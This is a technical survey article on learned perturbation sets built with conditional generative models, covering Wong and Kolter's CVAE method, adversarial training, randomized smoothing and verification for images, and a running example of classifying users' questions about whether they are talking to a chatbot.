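# Learned perturbation sets from conditional generative models, for images and for text

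## Perturbation sets, generators and certificates

A perturbation set is a collection of variants of one input, such as a photograph or a sentence, that a classifier should label the same way. Researchers use these sets to specify which changes a machine-learning system should withstand and, in some cases, to prove that it does. A one-line formula can define the whole set for some kinds of change, but nobody has one for a change of weather in a photograph or a change of wording in a question. A generative model trained on examples of the change can replace the formula, and its outputs form a learned perturbation set. Wong and Kolter developed this method for images in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (2020).

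### Perturbation sets and threat models

Interest in the subject grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a neural network misclassifies even though a person can hardly tell them from ordinary ones. To determine whether a classifier resists them, we first have to specify which altered inputs count. Let S(x) be the perturbation set of an input x, informally the examples that count as equivalent to x. The threat model states what an adversary may do to an input. Here the adversary may replace x with any member of S(x), but do nothing else. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the set of allowed changes as the formal description of the adversary's power.

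Let h be the classifier, y the correct label, and ℓ a loss function, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The adversary's problem is to

maximise ℓ(h(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x).

The worst-case loss at x is the maximum loss over the perturbation set. If it is low enough, no allowed change fools the classifier. Misclassifying one variant in a million hardly changes average accuracy, but that variant alone determines the worst-case loss, so it matters exactly which variants are in the set.

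The oldest choice of S(x) for images is the norm ball. An image is a list of numbers, so one can add a second list δ to it and limit the size of δ:

S(x) = { x + δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε }.

The subscript p specifies how to measure a perturbation's size. With p = ∞, no pixel value may change by more than ε. With p = 2, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the adversary can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives an example in which pixel values are rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. An ℓ₂ radius of 1.0 then allows a change, on the original scale, of 255 in one pixel or of 8 in each of a thousand.

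Norm balls describe faint noise well but other changes badly. According to Locus Lab, the research group that published the code for Wong and Kolter's method, a small ball leaves out most realistic changes in lighting, weather or viewing angle, and a ball large enough to include them also includes far too much else. For example, if every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, is brightened by 0.1, the picture still shows the same scene, but its ℓ₂ distance from the original is about 39. A ball of that radius also contains pictures in which a square of 22 by 22 pixels has gone from black to white, enough to erase the number on a distant speed-limit sign. Uniform brightening can be written as a formula, but some changes cannot. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a street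 sign under varying amounts of snow, a set of images that no simple expression describes.

Perturbation sets are even harder to define for sentences, because one cannot add a small δ to a sentence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, names two difficulties in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: text is discrete, and an altered text has to respect the meaning of the original. The usual way to handle the discreteness is to map each sentence to a vector with a function called an embedding, then draw a ball around the vector. But most points in the ball correspond to no sentence, and sentences with different meanings may have vectors that are close together. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this the embedding gap.

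### A running example: "Are you a robot?"

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to admit to being a machine whenever a user asks. In California, a bill from 2018 bans the use of bots that pose as humans in order to sell something or sway a vote. One part of the system is a classifier that detects whether a user is asking if the chatbot is a machine. The user might write "Are you a robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?", and the classifier should give all of these the same label.

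Gros, Li and Yu (2021), in *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset*, collected 6,800 messages for this task. Of these, 2,720 are positive, meaning that the system should clearly reply by confirming it is not human. Another 3,400 are negative, and the remaining 680 are ambiguous. The researchers chose many negatives that resemble the positives, so that a classifier could not rely on spotting "robot" or "are you a": "do you like robots?" and "are you a doctor?" are both negative. Changing one word can change a message's label, even though a complete rewrite may preserve it. For example, they label "are you a nice person?" positive but "are you a nice robot?" ambiguous, since the second user may already know they are talking to a robot and be asking whether it is nice.

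Even a very large list of rewordings can miss many that people use, and a guarantee over the list would not cover those. Gros and colleagues wrote a grammar of more than 150 rules that combine interchangeable phrases, and extended it with about 390 messages from 34 people. The positive part could produce over 100,000 distinct strings. They then turned the grammar into a classifier and ran it on 370 new messages from 31 crowd workers. It found 47.6% of the positive messages, while BERT, a pretrained language model that they had trained on the same data, found 93.7%. The workers were asked for creative phrasings, so everyday questions may be easier to catch.

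### Sets defined by a generator

A conditional generator is a function g(z, x) that takes an input x and a latent code z and returns a variant of x. The latent code is a vector of k numbers whose meaning is learned in training. For photographs, moving z in one direction might thicken the fog. For the chatbot, one code might turn "Are you a robot?" into "Am I talking to a machine?", and a nearby code might give "Is this a machine?". The generator learns from pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ is an observed variant of x.

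The latent ball is the set of codes with norm at most a radius ε. Wong and Kolter define the learned perturbation set as everything the generator produces from x as the code ranges over this ball:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

The perturbation set is still defined by a norm ball, but the ball is now in the space of codes instead of the space of images, and the generator maps it to a set whose shape is learned from data. The set is mathematically exact because, given the generator g and the radius ε, each candidate either is or is not the output of some code in the ball. Whether the set matches the real variations is an empirical question. A larger ε admits more real variants and, eventually, outputs that are not variants at all.

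A probabilistic version draws z at random from a distribution p_ε that gives no weight to codes outside the ball, for example a Gaussian truncated at radius ε. The generator's output θ = g(z, x) gives the parameters of a second distribution, from which one draws the variant. For an image, θ can be the mean value of each pixel; for a sentence, the natural counterpart is a table of word probabilities. The deterministic set, which includes all codes in the ball, suits questions about the worst case, while the probabilistic version is better for studying typical variants and sampling extra training data.

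Wong and Kolter's generator is derived from the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks that learn a latent code for data. The encoder maps an input to a Gaussian distribution over codes, and the decoder maps a code drawn from that distribution back to the input. The training objective is a reconstruction term minus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when the two agree. Without the penalty, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the encoder could collapse to a single code per input, and the prior would no longer cover the codes in use. The full objective is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data, so training raises this bound in place of the likelihood itself,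 which is intractable.

The conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) adapts this to cases where one input has many correct outputs. Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, introduced it with three networks. Applied to pairs, the encoder takes both x and x̃ and gives a distribution q(z | x, x̃). The prior network takes only x and gives p(z | x). The decoder takes z and x and produces the variant. Training maximises the right-hand side of

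log p(x̃ | x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] − KL( q(z | x, x̃) ‖ p(z | x) ),

where E_q is the average over codes from the encoder.

At the time of use there is no x̃, so only the prior network and the decoder are needed. A code u with ‖u‖ ≤ ε becomes z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u, where μ(x) and σ(x) are the prior network's mean and standard deviation, so the latent ball is centred at μ(x). This is reasonable because the KL penalty keeps the encoder's mean code for x̃ near that centre. For Gaussians of this type, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the encoder's mean and μ(x), measured in units of σ(x), plus terms that are never negative. A divergence of K therefore means that the encoder's mean is within √(2K) of μ(x) in those units. If the decoder also reconstructs x̃ well from that mean, a ball of radius √(2K) contains a code that decodes to something close to x̃.

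### Training and certifying over a set

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand the worst member of the set. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as a min-max problem, choosing the network's weights to minimise the average worst-case loss over the training data. In practice, each step first searches for a damaging variant, usually by projected gradient descent, which moves in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the ball. An ordinary training update then teaches the classifier the correct label for that variant. With a learned set, the search runs over z instead of pixels, and the procedure is otherwise the same. Adversarial training does not prove that the classifier is robust, because a damaging variant may exist even if the search fails to find one. Stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound.

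A certificate closes that gap: it is a proof, or a statistical bound at a stated confidence, that a prediction does not change anywhere in a stated set. Randomized smoothing obtains one from a vote. It replaces the classifier with a smoothed classifier, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times over and returns the most frequent label. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top label has probability at least p_A under the noise, and every other label at most p_B, the smoothed prediction stays the same for every shift smaller than

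R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, it comes to about 0.64. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so one estimates them from samples and accepts a small chance, fixed beforehand, that the certificate is wrong. To certify over a learned set, one adds the noise to the latent code, and R becomes a radius in latent space. The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier's internals, and so it applies to networks of any size.

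A deterministic verifier takes the network's equations and a region of inputs, and tries to prove without sampling that every point in the region gets the same label. Given enough time, a complete verifier always reaches a definite answer, while an incomplete one may return "unknown". Many verifiers replace the network's curved functions with simpler bounds that enclose the true behaviour. A proof over the enclosure holds for the real network, but a counterexample may be spurious, in which case the verifier has to tighten the bounds and try again. Wu and colleagues apply this to learned sets by joining generator and classifier into one network whose input is z, so that the region to check is again a plain ball. A benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) has the same form, with sheared handwritten digits as the variants. The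 main obstacle is the amount of computation, which grows quickly with the size of the networks.

### What a guarantee over rewordings would mean

For the chatbot, a certificate at x = "Are you a robot?" would prove that the classifier labels every member of S(x) as a question about identity. A test on a thousand rewordings supports only an estimate of how often the classifier errs. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) sets a similar standard for guard models, which are classifiers that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. A guard model should give the same label to an answer and all its paraphrases, though "all" covers only the paraphrases that the researchers prompted a language model to write. Any such guarantee covers only a particular set of variations on one input, so certifying every question in a dataset proves nothing about a question that lies outside all of those sets.

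The value of a certificate therefore depends on how S(x) is defined. If S(x) contained only changes of punctuation, a developer could certify nearly every question and learn almost nothing about how the chatbot will treat its users. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) includes a lemma that, for finite lists of edits, extending the list can weaken the guarantee but never strengthen it. A high certified percentage may therefore reflect a good classifier or a set that contains only minor changes, and two percentages are comparable only if they were measured over the same set.

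Wrong members of S(x) can also make a correct classifier fail certification. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and got back "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The new sentence no longer asks whether the user is talking to a human. If S(x) includes it, a classifier can be certified only by mislabelling it.

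Wu and colleagues concede that a guarantee over a learned set is only as good as the generator behind it, but they point out that a failed verification produces a counterexample, which a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. For text that inspection should be easy, since the counterexample is a sentence. A successful verification produces no counterexample to inspect, so the certificate looks the same even if the set lacks half the real rewordings or contains sentences that aren't rewordings but that the classifier wrongly gives the original's label.

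## Training a perturbation set on image pairs

The value of such a certificate depends mostly on how developers collect pairs, fit a generator to them and choose a radius, all before anyone trains a classifier. Wong and Kolter followed this procedure on three image datasets: moved and rotated digits, corrupted photographs, and scenes under different lighting. The corrupted photographs illustrate the steps best.

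### Collecting pairs and fitting the generator

The method assumes nothing about the kind of change, so developers specify which variations matter only through the pairs they collect. Wong and Kolter started from CIFAR10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. From a public companion dataset, which contains the same photographs after 15 kinds of synthetic damage, they took the most severe version of each kind. They dropped three kinds of random noise because pixel norm balls already describe them well. Twelve corruptions remained: defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur; snow, frost and fog; changes in brightness and contrast; and elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. The 50,000 training photographs give 600,000 pairs, in which x is the clean photograph and x̃ a damaged copy. Wong and Kolter set aside one photograph in fifty, with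 all its copies, for validation.

They then trained a CVAE on the likelihood bound. The decoder's output is the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, so the reconstruction term is, up to a constant, minus half the squared error between the output and the real variant. A weight β on the KL penalty controls the balance between the two terms. For CIFAR10, β rose from 0 to 0.01 over the first 400 of 1,000 passes through the data. Because this penalty is so light, the encoder can place a code far from the prior network's mean if that improves the reconstruction. The decoder also receives x and has to learn only the change, which should reduce the blur that VAEs are known for. Training took 22 hours on one graphics card.

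The latent ball limits the size of u, where z = μ(x) + σ(x)·u and the prior network computes μ(x) and σ(x) from the image x, so the same u gives a different z for each image. For example, if the prior network gives one coordinate a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for a frog, but −1 and 0.1 for a truck, then u = 3 becomes z = 3.5 for the frog and z = −0.7 for the truck. The whole dataset shares one radius ε, but the region of z it covers varies from image to image. Wu and colleagues point out that, because of this scaling, the same radius can also represent different amounts of change under two different generators.

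### Choosing the radius

Once the generator is ready, the encoder assigns a mean code μ(x, x̃) to each validation pair. Wong and Kolter express these codes in the prior network's coordinates and set the radius to the largest norm:

ε = maxᵢ ‖ ( μ(xᵢ, x̃ᵢ) − μ(xᵢ) ) / σ(xᵢ) ‖₂.

Locus Lab works through the calculation for a single photograph of a frog and its 12 corrupted copies. The largest norm is 10.6, which rounds up to a radius of 11. Locus Lab then checks the result by searching the ball for the code whose output is closest to each corrupted copy. After 50 gradient steps, the mean squared error is below 0.002. Because this toy example uses the same copies for training and for choosing the radius, Locus Lab recommends held-out pairs for real use.

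The maximum guarantees that the ball contains the mean code of every validation variant, but the ball may also admit outputs that resemble no real variant. Wong and Kolter accept this because, for an adversarial threat model, they prefer a set that is too large to one that leaves out real changes. That seems right for finding weaknesses but less clearly right for certification, where a member with the wrong label can count against a classifier that classifies it correctly.

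Using the maximum norm as the radius makes the ball much larger than one that contains most of the codes. On CIFAR10 the radius is 28, although three quarters of the codes have a norm of at most 10.2. In k dimensions, a ball of radius 28 has (28/10.2)ᵏ times the volume of a ball of radius 10.2. That ratio is about 24,000 in ten dimensions, and the CIFAR10 generator uses about 500 dimensions.

One mislabelled pair can make this much worse. Suppose someone has labelled a picture of a truck as a foggy copy of the frog, and the encoder gives that pair a mean code of norm 60. The radius then rises from 28 to 60 for every image in the dataset, even if the other 11,999 validation pairs are correct. The perturbation set now includes codes from a region where the generator had almost no training examples, so its outputs there could be anything. A second bad pair with norm 50 would have no effect,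 since only the largest value counts. Collecting more validation data doesn't help, because extra pairs can never lower the maximum and may raise it.

A high percentile, such as the 99th, would be much less sensitive to a single error, but it might exclude one real variant in a hundred. Alternatively, a person could inspect the few pairs with the largest norms before fixing the radius. We can't judge how serious the problem is in practice from Wong and Kolter's CIFAR10 experiment, because software made all the corrupted copies and every pair is correct. Pairs collected from people or from the web will probably include some bad ones.

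### Attacking and training in latent space

The attack searches over u for a damaging variant, and the generator stays fixed while the classifier trains. In the CIFAR10 experiment, each training attack started at u = 0 and took seven steps of length 5.6 within the full radius of 28. Evaluation attacks took 50 steps, each one twentieth of the radius. Locus Lab's demonstration attacks an ordinary classifier in this way and produces a blurred image of a frog that the classifier labels as a cat. The frog is still easy to recognize, and the blur resembles one of the corruptions in the training pairs.

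### Moved and rotated digits

Wong and Kolter checked their method against known answers using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with changes that a formula can describe. For one set, which they call "rotation, translation and skew", their code rotates a digit by up to 45 degrees either way, scales it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and places it at random in a 42 by 42 pixel frame. An exact formula will always beat a learned approximation here, so the test is useful for measuring how much data the approximation needs.

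The generator needs few perturbed copies of each digit for training. When it received fresh random copies throughout training, its approximation error was 0.11. This is the mean squared error of the closest member of the set that the search found. With a single fixed copy of each digit, the approximation error was 0.10, but the average error of a random member rose from 0.54 to 0.61, and the largest error that an attack could find rose from 1.03 to 1.34. Five copies per digit brought both of these figures back to or below their original levels. One copy of each may be enough because the roughly 60,000 digits in the training set together cover many rotations and positions, even if each digit appears in only one.

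The method did much worse on plain ℓ∞ noise of size 0.3. The approximation error was 0.25 for one architecture and 0.27 for another, and the KL divergence was about 600, compared with 22 for the moved digits. This makes sense because learned sets suit changes with a few underlying causes. A rotation takes one number to describe, but independent noise takes one number per pixel.

### Twelve corruptions in one set

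A single CIFAR10 generator learned all 12 corruptions. Its perturbation set contains approximations of the held-out corrupted images with a mean squared error of 0.005, compared with 0.029 for random members of the set. It also contains blends of corruptions that are absent from the data, such as an image partway between fog and defocus blur.

Wong and Kolter then compared several ways of training a classifier. The table below gives accuracy in percent. The unseen corruptions are Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation, which were not in any method's training data. In the last three columns, an attacker searches the learned set at the stated radius. The radii 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the latent norms.

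| Training method | Clean | 12 corruptions | Unseen corruptions | ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean images only | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Corrupted images as extra data | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial training over the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |
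| Adversarial training on ℓ∞ pixel noise | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 23.6 |

At radius 3.9, adversarial training over the learned set reaches 66.1%, compared with 37.2% for training directly on the corrupted images. At radius 10.2, the figures are 55.6% and 17.8%. The paper's text overstates the gap at radius 3.9 by comparing 66% with 17.8%, which is the result for training directly on the corrupted images at radius 10.2. Standard training also happens to reach 17.8% at radius 3.9.

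Much of the improvement comes from the generator rather than the attack. Training on random samples alone brings accuracy to 63.3% at radius 3.9, and adversarial training adds less than three points. At radius 10.2, it adds 12 points. A classifier made robust to pixel noise withstands the attacks better than one trained on the actual corruptions, but it does far worse on ordinary corrupted images.

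These large gaps call for some caution because the same generator supplied both the training examples and the test attacks. On the first three columns, whose images the generator did not make, adversarial training over the learned set beats training on corrupted images by 2.6 to 4.9 points. That gain is still useful, especially since it includes clean images, where pixel-noise defences usually lose accuracy. Adversarial training over the learned set lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points relative to standard training.

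### A smaller radius removes whole types of change

The corruptions occupy different ranges of latent norm, so radius 3.9, the median, does not cover the milder half of each one. Wong and Kolter found that a ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. The generator was not given the names of the corruptions. The ordering probably comes from the KL penalty, which penalizes codes far from the centre, so that only changes that take a lot of information to describe end up there.

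The 66.1% at radius 3.9 is therefore mostly a result about blur and compression, and it offers little reassurance to a developer worried about snow. Even a radius of 10.2 leaves out a quarter of the codes. For any learned set, it would help to list which kinds of variant each radius includes. If paraphrases behave the same way, a smaller radius might include single-word changes but exclude every completely reworded question, though we can't determine that from image results.

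### Changes of lighting

The third dataset contains about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. None of these conditions counts as the original, so Wong and Kolter trained on random pairs of photographs of the same scene. They held out 25 scenes for validation and 30 for testing. At a resolution of 125 by 187 pixels, the radius was 17 and the approximation error was 0.006, so the generator worked on rooms that were not in its training data.

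The detailed table for this experiment appears to have two column headings swapped. It lists 0.049 as the largest error within the set and 0.13 as the average error. A maximum cannot be smaller than an average, and the paper's summary table gives 0.049 as the average. With the headings corrected, the average error is almost unchanged at 500 by 750 pixels, at 0.048, and the error of the best member rises only to 0.009. The largest error rises from 0.13 to 0.33.

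The classifier here labelled every pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. Under attack at the full radius, a model trained on one fixed lighting angle labelled 14.9% of pixels correctly. Training on all the real lightings raised this to 27.1%, and adversarial training over the learned set raised it to 35.4%. At the median radius of 7.35, the last two methods were almost equal, at 38.0% and 39.4%.

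Unlike on CIFAR10, adversarial training with the learned set lowered performance on ordinary photographs under varied lighting, from 45.2% for the model trained on the real photographs to 41.7%. Training on random samples from the generator also gave worse results than training on the real photographs at every radius. The dataset already has 25 real lightings per scene, so artificial ones may add little except the generator's mistakes.

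The attacks at radius 17 also show a drawback of a maximum-based radius. Wong and Kolter report that these attacks begin to cast dark shadows that obscure the objects. A person might not be able to name the material in such a region either, so some of the errors at that radius are probably due more to the perturbation set than to the classifier.

### Learning variations without pairs

Pairs can be expensive. To photograph one street in sunshine and in snow, someone has to return to the same spot in different weather, whereas sunny and snowy pictures of different streets are easy to find. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, use unpaired collections of this kind. Let A be a collection of traffic signs in clear weather and B a collection in snow. They learn a function G(x, δ), where x comes from A and δ is random, by minimising

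d( P_B , distribution of G(x, δ) ),

where P_B is the distribution of images in B and d measures the distance between two distributions. In other words, the outputs taken together should look like B.

Their generator is MUNIT, an existing system for translating images from one style to another. It combines autoencoders with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. MUNIT splits an image into a content code and a second code for everything else, such as the weather. G keeps the content and varies the rest.

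Matching distributions is a weaker requirement than reproducing pairs. A generator that turned every sunny stop sign into a snowy speed-limit sign, and every sunny speed-limit sign into a snowy stop sign, could match B perfectly. MUNIT's split into two codes is meant to prevent such swaps, but the CVAE's reconstruction error penalises them directly, because the correct x̃ is known. Unpaired data also lacks the x̃ needed to measure the approximation error on held-out data.

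The practical results are still strong. Robey and colleagues improved accuracy on corrupted versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by up to 30 percentage points over their baselines. Robey's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports further tests. In one, the classifiers and the generator were trained only on traffic signs with no snow or the lightest of five levels of snow. Accuracy on the heaviest level was 52.8% with standard training and 68.4% with training that used the generator. A brightness generator trained on German traffic signs also raised accuracy on darkened images in a different sign dataset from 47.6% to 73.0%. Two generators, such as one for brightness and one for contrast, can be chained if no single collection shows both changes.

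Robey also saved copies of one generator at different stages of its training and used each to train a classifier. After ten training steps, the generator produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it did no better than the baseline. Later copies produced progressively better classifiers.

In most of these experiments, random samples from the generator worked better than a search for the worst case. This is compatible with Wong and Kolter's results, because Robey tested on real images with natural variation, without an attacker. In Wong and Kolter's comparable columns, for the 12 corruptions and the unseen ones, random sampling and adversarial training are within half a point of each other. The search helps when an attacker chooses the worst member of the set.

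Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, require neither pairs nor two collections. They start from StyleGAN, a GAN for realistic images such as faces, and divide its latent code into a part a that determines the label and a part b that does not. If dec is the image generator and x = dec(a, b), the perturbation set is

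S(x) = { dec(a, b′) : b′ any allowed value of the irrelevant part }.

In StyleGAN, the codes for coarse detail control properties such as pose, while those for fine detail mainly control colour. Gowal and colleagues vary the fine codes by replacing them with codes from other faces, choosing the combination that most worsens the classifier's predictions. Training a smile detector on the resulting images reduced its error rate by 21%.

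The approach depends on a split between a and b in which b doesn't affect the label. If b affects it at all, the set contains mislabelled members by construction. Gowal and colleagues concede that a suitable split is rarely available, because it isn't always known which variations should affect the label. Wong and Kolter object that it is hard to say what the set covers when nobody has specified the variation in advance. A developer who collects pairs can at least point to the changes the set was meant to capture.

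### Later uses of learned sets

Wu and colleagues trained CVAEs by Wong and Kolter's procedure for their deterministic proofs, with a separate generator for each type of change. They used small classifiers and gave the verifier 20 minutes per image. Of 100 correctly classified CIFAR10 images, it certified 84 against fog at a latent radius of 0.1, 64 at 0.2 and 11 at 0.5. Brightness was easier, with 86 certified even at 0.5. For sheared handwritten digits, the count fell from 76 at radius 0.1 to 4 at 0.2.

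These radii can't be compared directly with the much larger 17 and 28, because they come from different generators. Wong and Kolter derived their radii from observed variants, but Wu and colleagues picked theirs to suit the verifier, so a proof at radius 0.1 does not establish what share of real foggy pictures it covers.

The experiment on sheared digits also shows why average accuracy is a poor substitute for a certificate. Two training methods that did not use the learned set reached similar accuracy on samples from it, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at radius 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of images for the first and 73.8% for the second. Training on random samples from a learned model of the change improved both results, to 96.5% accuracy and 86.6% of images certified.

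Robey's dissertation extends the unpaired approach to domain generalization, where a classifier learns from several sources of data and must work on a new one. In one medical dataset, the sources are hospitals that supplied images of cells. The method learns transformations between the training sources and constrains the classifier to predict consistently under them. This improved results on some benchmarks by up to 30 percentage points, but the method doesn't use a latent ball or provide a certificate.

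The dissertation leaves open how accurate a learned model of variation must be to make a classifier robust. It also covers language models, but does not use learned perturbation sets for them. Its defence against malicious prompts, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses to those copies.

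## The two conditions a learned set should meet, and the one they omit

Robey leaves open how accurate a learned model of variation must be, and answering that requires a definition of accuracy. Wong and Kolter define two conditions for a learned set and prove that training a CVAE works towards both. Neither condition requires every member of the set to be a true variant, although certification relies on every member being one.

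### The two definitions

Let (x, x̃) be an observed pair and d a distance between inputs, such as mean squared error.

S(x) satisfies the necessary subset property (Definition 1) for the pair (x, x̃), with approximation error at most δ, if it contains an x′ with d(x′, x̃) < δ.

Definition 2 (sufficient likelihood property): a probabilistic perturbation set meets this condition for the pair, with likelihood at least δ, if

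E_z[ p_θ(x̃) ] ≥ δ, where θ = g(z, x) and z is drawn from p_ε.

A small δ is good in Definition 1, but a large δ is good in Definition 2. For the chatbot, suppose x is "Are you a robot?" and x̃ is "Am I talking to a machine?" Definition 1 requires some code in the latent ball to produce x̃ or something close to it. Definition 2 concerns how likely a random code is to produce x̃.

The names are misleading, because the two properties together are not a necessary and sufficient condition for anything, and a set can have both and still be poor. "Necessary" means that the observed variants must form a subset of S(x), at least approximately. "Sufficient" refers to an amount of likelihood.

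One code whose output is close to x̃ is enough to establish the first property for a given pair, so the error that a gradient search reaches is an upper bound on the true minimum. For the second property, Wong and Kolter draw five random codes per pair and compute the mean squared error between x̃ and the resulting outputs, averaged over the test set. They call this the expected approximation error and report it instead of the likelihood. With a Gaussian decoder, a low average error implies a high average likelihood, but the converse does not hold.

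### Why a well-trained CVAE captures the observed variants

Theorem 1 derives the first property from the two terms of the training objective. The result isn't obvious, because the objective averages over the encoder's codes, while the perturbation set uses a ball around the prior network's mean. Suppose that for the pair (x, x̃) training has reached

E_q[ log p(x̃ | z, x) ] ≥ R and KL( q(z | x, x̃) ‖ p(z | x) ) ≤ ½ Σᵢ Kᵢ,

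where ½Kᵢ bounds the divergence in latent dimension i. Let m be the number of values in an input, and let r be the radius of a ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard Gaussian in k dimensions. Then some code z satisfies

‖ (z − μ(x)) / σ(x) ‖₂ ≤ ε and ‖ g(z, x) − x̃ ‖₂² ≤ δ, with

ε = Br + √(Σᵢ Kᵢ) and δ = −(2R + m log 2π) / (1 − α).

The constant B depends on the Kᵢ. The paper's appendix omits the factor ½ from the KL assumption, but the algebra of the proof needs it.

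The proof begins with the reconstruction term. For a Gaussian decoder with variance 1, the log-likelihood is −½‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² − ½m log 2π. The first assumption therefore bounds the average squared error over the encoder's codes by D = −2R − m log 2π. Each code can be written as z = μ(x, x̃) + σ(x, x̃)·v, where v is standard Gaussian. If every v with ‖v‖ ≤ r gave an error above D/(1 − α), this ball, which has probability 1 − α, would alone contribute more than D to the average, contradicting the bound. So at least one v within radius r has an error of at most D/(1 − α), which is the theorem's δ.

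This code is close to the encoder's mean, but the perturbation set measures distance from the prior network's mean. In each dimension, let s be the gap between the two means divided by the prior's standard deviation, and let t be the encoder's variance divided by the prior's. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is ½(t − 1 − log t + s²), so the second assumption gives

t − 1 − log t + s² ≤ Kᵢ.

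Since t − 1 − log t is never negative, s² ≤ Kᵢ. Since s² is never negative either, t − log t ≤ 1 + Kᵢ, so t is at most bᵢ, the larger root of t − log t = 1 + Kᵢ. Let B be the largest of the √bᵢ. A bounded divergence thus limits both how far the encoder's mean can be from the prior's and how much wider its distribution can be than the prior's.

In the prior network's coordinates, the code found in the first step is v·σ(x, x̃)/σ(x) plus the vector of gaps s. The first term has length at most Br and the second at most √(ΣKᵢ). By the triangle inequality, their sum has length at most Br + √(ΣKᵢ) = ε, which completes the proof. The first step depends on the Gaussian decoder, so discrete text needs a different version of that step.

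As the Kᵢ go to 0, ε shrinks to r, and as R approaches its maximum, δ goes to 0. Wong and Kolter note that real VAEs may never reach these limits. The two limits can't both hold for an input with two different variants, because zero divergence would mean that the encoder gives both variants the same distribution of codes, and the decoder cannot turn the same codes into two different images without error.

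### An estimate for CIFAR10

Wong and Kolter report an average KL divergence of 69.3 for the CIFAR10 corruptions. The latent space has about 500 dimensions (their architecture tables list 512 for the encoder and 500 for the decoder). We can use these figures to estimate roughly the radius that Theorem 1 guarantees.

The sum of the Kᵢ is twice 69.3, or 138.6, and its square root is 11.8. If the divergence is spread evenly over 500 dimensions, each Kᵢ is 0.277. The larger root of t − log t = 1.277 is about 1.94, so B is about 1.4. Half the mass of a 500-dimensional standard Gaussian lies within r = 22.3 of its centre. The guaranteed radius is then

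ε ≈ 1.39 × 22.3 + 11.8 ≈ 43,

well above the 28 that Wong and Kolter use.

An even spread is the most favourable assumption, because B depends on the worst dimension. If 50 dimensions carried all the divergence, B would be about 2.3 and the radius about 64. A smaller r doesn't help, because getting ε down to 28 would require r below 12, and a ball of that size holds less than one part in 10⁶⁰ of the Gaussian's probability mass. The error bound divides by that share, so it would become meaningless.

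It is therefore the measured error, not the theorem, that shows the ball of radius 28 contains the corrupted test images. The encoder's mean codes reproduce these images with an average mean squared error of 0.005. Wong and Kolter's gradient search starts from those codes and gives 0.006. The search should never end up worse than its starting point, so it evidently missed the minimum, but both figures are upper bounds on the minimum error and both are small.

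The estimate is much larger than the observed norms because the proof can't use the encoder's mean code, since a low average error over a distribution doesn't imply a low error at its mean. In 500 dimensions a typical draw is about 22 standard deviations from the mean, so the proof has to allow for a good code that far out. In practice the mean code works well and is usually much closer to the centre of the ball.

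To get the guarantee, a developer could enlarge the ball from 28 to 43, but that would multiply its volume by more than 10⁹⁰ and add codes that the decoder probably almost never saw in training. The measurement covers only the pairs that someone has tested. The theorem does not remove this limit, because R and the Kᵢ are also values for a particular pair.

### The average member of the set

Theorem 2 concerns random members. For codes drawn from the prior and truncated at radius r, it states that

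E_u[ ‖ g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) − x̃ ‖₂² ] ≤ −H (2R + m log 2π) / (1 − α).

This is the error bound of Theorem 1 multiplied by a constant H. Because the exponential function is convex, an upper bound on the average squared error gives a lower bound on the average likelihood, as Definition 2 requires.

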